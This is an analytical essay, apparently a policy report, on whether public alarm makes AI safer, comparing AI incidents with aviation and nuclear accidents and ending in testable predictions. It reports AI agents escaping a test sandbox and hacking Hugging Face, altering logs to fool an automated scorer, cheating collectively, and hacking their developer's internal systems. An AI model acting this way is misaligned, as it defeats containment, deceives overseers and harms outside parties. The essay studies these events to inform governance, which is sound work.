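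It is hard to tell whether public concern has made AI safer, partly because most of the measures are too new. The rules for American reactors after Three Mile Island took years to reduce unplanned shutdowns, and researchers could see the decline only because plants had been recording shutdowns since before the accident. AI has no comparable record, so nobody can count the attacks on software that Anthropic may have prevented by restricting Claude Mythos.

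The new laws may also have changed less than it seems. Several large developers had published safety plans before California required them to. The law makes it harder for them to drop those plans quietly. But to show that it has changed how developers act, a researcher would need evidence that a company took a precaution it would otherwise have skipped.

California may eventually provide better evidence. State law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. But companies may report more incidents simply because they have become more willing to report. The law also applied to all the large developers at once, so there is no similar unaffected group to compare them with. And because the state did not collect these reports before 2026, any trend will take several years to appear.

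## How AI differs from aircraft, chemical plants and reactors

Public alarm improved the safety of aircraft, chemical plants and reactors most when several conditions held at once. People could see the accident and identify its victims. Investigators could establish the cause, and someone had already proposed a remedy. A regulator could carry out inspections, companies suffered when a rival had an accident, and there was time to fix the fault before it caused another accident. Most of these conditions hold only partly for AI.

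Many researchers doubt that such comparisons are useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics she cites object that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, changes fast, and has risks that experts disagree about. Hatz replies that even a flawed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, avoid some of the criticism by comparing AI with civilian reactors instead of nuclear weapons.

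### Accidents and victims

AI's closest equivalent to a reactor accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from their isolated test environment onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

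The victim was a company, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, seemed more impressed than angry. He thanked OpenAI's team and called the attack "quite mind-blowing" (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). The Colgan families had lobbied Congress, but this attack left no bereaved relatives to do the same. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths play that role for one kind of AI harm, but nobody yet plays it for the danger of losing control of AI systems.

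People might not realize that AI caused an accident, even a deadly one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports halting the development of more capable AI, gives the example of a pandemic.

 

Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no sign that AI was used. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models so that no single company's records would reveal the plan. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could immediately confirm whether AI was involved.

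### Finding the cause

After the 2025 collision over Washington, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was far smaller. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises by three people. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, another research group.

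*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out, but the investigators depended on the company for access. One reader commented that OpenAI's terms were extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should compel companies to cooperate after severe incidents. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complains that OpenAI failed to release the logs he had asked for.

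METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves. Running the models would let them check whether a mistake recurs, whereas crash investigators cannot put the same pilot back in the same cockpit. But the AI agents under investigation may have altered the logs, a problem that flight recorders don't cause. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents managed to alter some of the logs her team relied on, mainly to fool an automated scorer.

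It is easier to find out how the models escaped than why they tried to. Engineers understand the physics of car crashes, so a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that there is no comparable theory for AI models, so a model that passes its tests may still behave dangerously in ordinary use.

Records of smaller failures are also poor. The AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation's practice of learning from shared records, but it relies on news reports, which seldom contain enough technical detail. Since the database began recording companies' responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had a recorded response (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI (*Open Problems in AI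 Incident Governance*, 2026). In aviation, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026).

Compulsory reporting may miss important cases too. California's law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Hugging Face attack killed or injured no one and only arguably meets the conditions for deception, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to the state.

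### Remedies and inspectors

Some remedies were already available when the attack happened. Klonick, a law professor, thinks the incident showed that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and set up its test environment badly. She recommends compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to outsiders. None of these requires a scientific breakthrough. But nobody had a proven method for making a model that has no tendency to cheat.

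Congress may also choose the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two congressmen proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers report safety incidents and build a way to shut down their systems. Klonick objects that a kill switch addresses the machine's power, when the problem was the company's carelessness. The switch would also have been useless during the week when OpenAI did not know its models were attacking anyone. The bill's reporting requirement looks more valuable.

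Even good rules need someone to check that companies follow them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. It proposes four levels of audit. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' control over their own safety tests with Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. It adds that expertise accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

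The US government can still act forcefully even though it can inspect little. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its strongest models after Amazon found a way around their safeguards, as Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). It lifted the controls two weeks later. But most existing and proposed rules do not cover models used only inside companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

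### A rival's accident

After Three Mile Island, utilities policed each other through their self-regulating body, INPO, because one accident could hurt them all. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, credits INPO's success to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation, and public trust that the utilities shared and could easily lose. INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the NRC warnings that the utility had ignored.

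AI companies share some of these losses. After the July attack, other AI executives pressed OpenAI to explain what had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). But customers who stop trusting one company can often switch to another the same day, so an accident at one company may help its rivals. The June export controls applied only to Anthropic.

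Trout proposes that AI developers should pay for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and that the law should require them to insure against this liability. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large losses. One company's accident could then raise everyone's premiums, which would give rivals a reason to care about each other's safety.

### Time to correct

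Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months. After Three Mile Island, the risk of unplanned reactor outages took years to fall by a fifth, while reactor designs changed little. AI changes much faster. Cotra writes that more than a thousand agents worked together to cheat in July, whereas typical known cases six months earlier involved single agents. At that rate, AI could change as much three or four times in the 22 months that Congress has spent on collision warnings since the Washington crash.

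A second failure may have followed within days. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incident, says that an even more capable OpenAI model hacked the company's internal systems on 19 July, two days before OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the first attack.

Software has one advantage over aircraft. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June. But the company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

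### Would a limited accident lead to reform?

Some researchers expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini asked several experts whether the Hugging Face attack was that event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought the attack might not lead to regulation by itself but added to a series of events that had alarmed American officials. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that public but survivable failures now look more likely than early AI safety researchers assumed, because AI's abilities are uneven and progress may be slower than they feared.

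Sceptics expect people to explain such failures away. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea of "normalization of deviance", which comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until the seals failed in 1986, killing seven astronauts. AI companies could treat each release without a catastrophe in the same way. The argument is based on three famous disasters, which show how organisations come to ignore warnings but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

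A warning can also make people want more AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that after a cyberattack, the public may demand better AI defences instead of limits on AI. Hugging Face had a similar response when it was attacked. American models refused to analyse the attack because the work looked too much like hacking, so the company used a Chinese model, and Delangue concluded that defenders need models without such restrictions.

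About seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He held a hearing on 30 September, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By early December Congress had passed no law in response. That is weak evidence for the sceptics, because Congress had also not finished its response to the Washington collision, which happened 18 months earlier.

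### Can alarm work before a disaster?

Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan if the worst one would leave no chance to try again. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant argues that only a narrow range of AIs would be smart enough to frighten people but not smart enough to succeed if they tried to take over. Another replies that an AI could kill many people without being able to take over a country. Cotra fears that July's attack may be the last clear warning, because future agents could be better at hiding what they have done.

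*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a shock would help only if people were already worried and had prepared a response. This fits the air crashes, after which Congress had earlier proposals to adopt.

The nuclear record suggests that early alarm can work, but not always. American opponents of nuclear power helped win stricter cooling standards before Three Mile Island. The physicist Leó Szilárd had less success when he tried to limit the spread of fission research before anyone had built an atomic bomb. After the war, the great powers seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union rejected the American plan. The reactor campaigners had to persuade only one government, which already licensed every plant, whereas limits on the most powerful AI might require several rival governments to agree.

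Industries can learn from near misses without suffering a catastrophe, but US airlines learned from them only when the danger was obvious. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Those cases are more likely to lead to reform if people see them as near misses rather than harmless bugs.

### Would development move abroad?

At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. A reactor cannot move to escape a new rule, but an AI company could train its next model in another country, and customers could use a foreign model. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model shows that customers can switch quickly, but not that developers would move.

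Others deny that regulation and innovation conflict. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to aviation's early record. In 1959, American and Canadian passengers faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each flight. Kierans and colleagues add that strict documentation rules for aircraft software did not stifle innovation. These examples show that an industry can grow under strict rules, but they do not show what happens when its main foreign rival has looser ones.

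Governments could make moving harder by controlling the supply of advanced chips, much as they control nuclear material. Hatz describes several such proposals, but also cites a warning that rivals will not accept an arrangement that locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union saw the American plan as that kind of arrangement.

### Predictions that could fail

Suppose an AI system's failure kills at least ten people and officials publicly name the failure as a main cause. If the aviation pattern holds, then within about two years independent investigators should publish a detailed account of the cause, and Congress or a regulator should adopt a binding rule. The main remedy should be one that somebody had proposed before the accident. A measurable fall in accidents would take longer.

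Four of the five air crashes described earlier led to a law or binding rule within roughly that time. The fifth, the Washington collision, had not after 22 months. These were famous crashes, so the usual rate is probably lower. One AI accident that led to no binding rule would weaken the prediction, and two or three would be strong evidence against it.

The other conditions and disputes lead to predictions of their own:

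| If this is true | Expect this | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators need legal powers to find causes | Investigations that rely on a company's permission do not trace a failure to specific training | A voluntary investigation does so |
| Known remedies are the easiest to adopt | Within a year of an accident, escapes from test environments fall, but cheating inside them continues | Cheating falls just as fast |
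| Inspectors find what companies miss or hide | In their first year, outside auditors find a serious failure that the company had not disclosed | Auditors with deep access find none |
| Companies police rivals only when they share the cost | AI companies create a body that can punish members only after the government threatens all of them | They create one without such a threat |
| AI changes too fast for ordinary lawmaking | A similar accident happens before the rule that followed the first one takes effect | The rule takes effect first |
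| People explain limited accidents away | By July 2028, no federal law requires outside checks on how companies contain models in internal tests | Such a law is in force |
| Alarm can work before a disaster | Congress lets a regulator block dangerous models before an AI failure kills ten people | The deaths come first |
| Strict rules drive development abroad | Within three years of a strict law, the companies it covers move a larger share of their biggest training runs abroad | The share stays the same or falls |

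The public will probably also be most alarmed by the most vivid AI harms, even when others are larger. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or user, mostly deepfakes, seemed to produce the greatest demand for legislation. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. The incident database reflects what journalists choose to cover, so this evidence is only suggestive.

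Researchers could test the prediction by choosing several harms now, such as deepfakes, fraud, faulty medical advice and chatbot-related suicides. Two years later, they could compare each harm's deaths, injuries and financial losses with its news coverage and the number of new laws about it. If coverage and laws were in proportion to the damage, the prediction would have failed. The test would leave out catastrophes that have not happened yet. These may get too little attention because they seem abstract, or too much because a story about escaped AI agents is more exciting than one about a wrong diagnosis.
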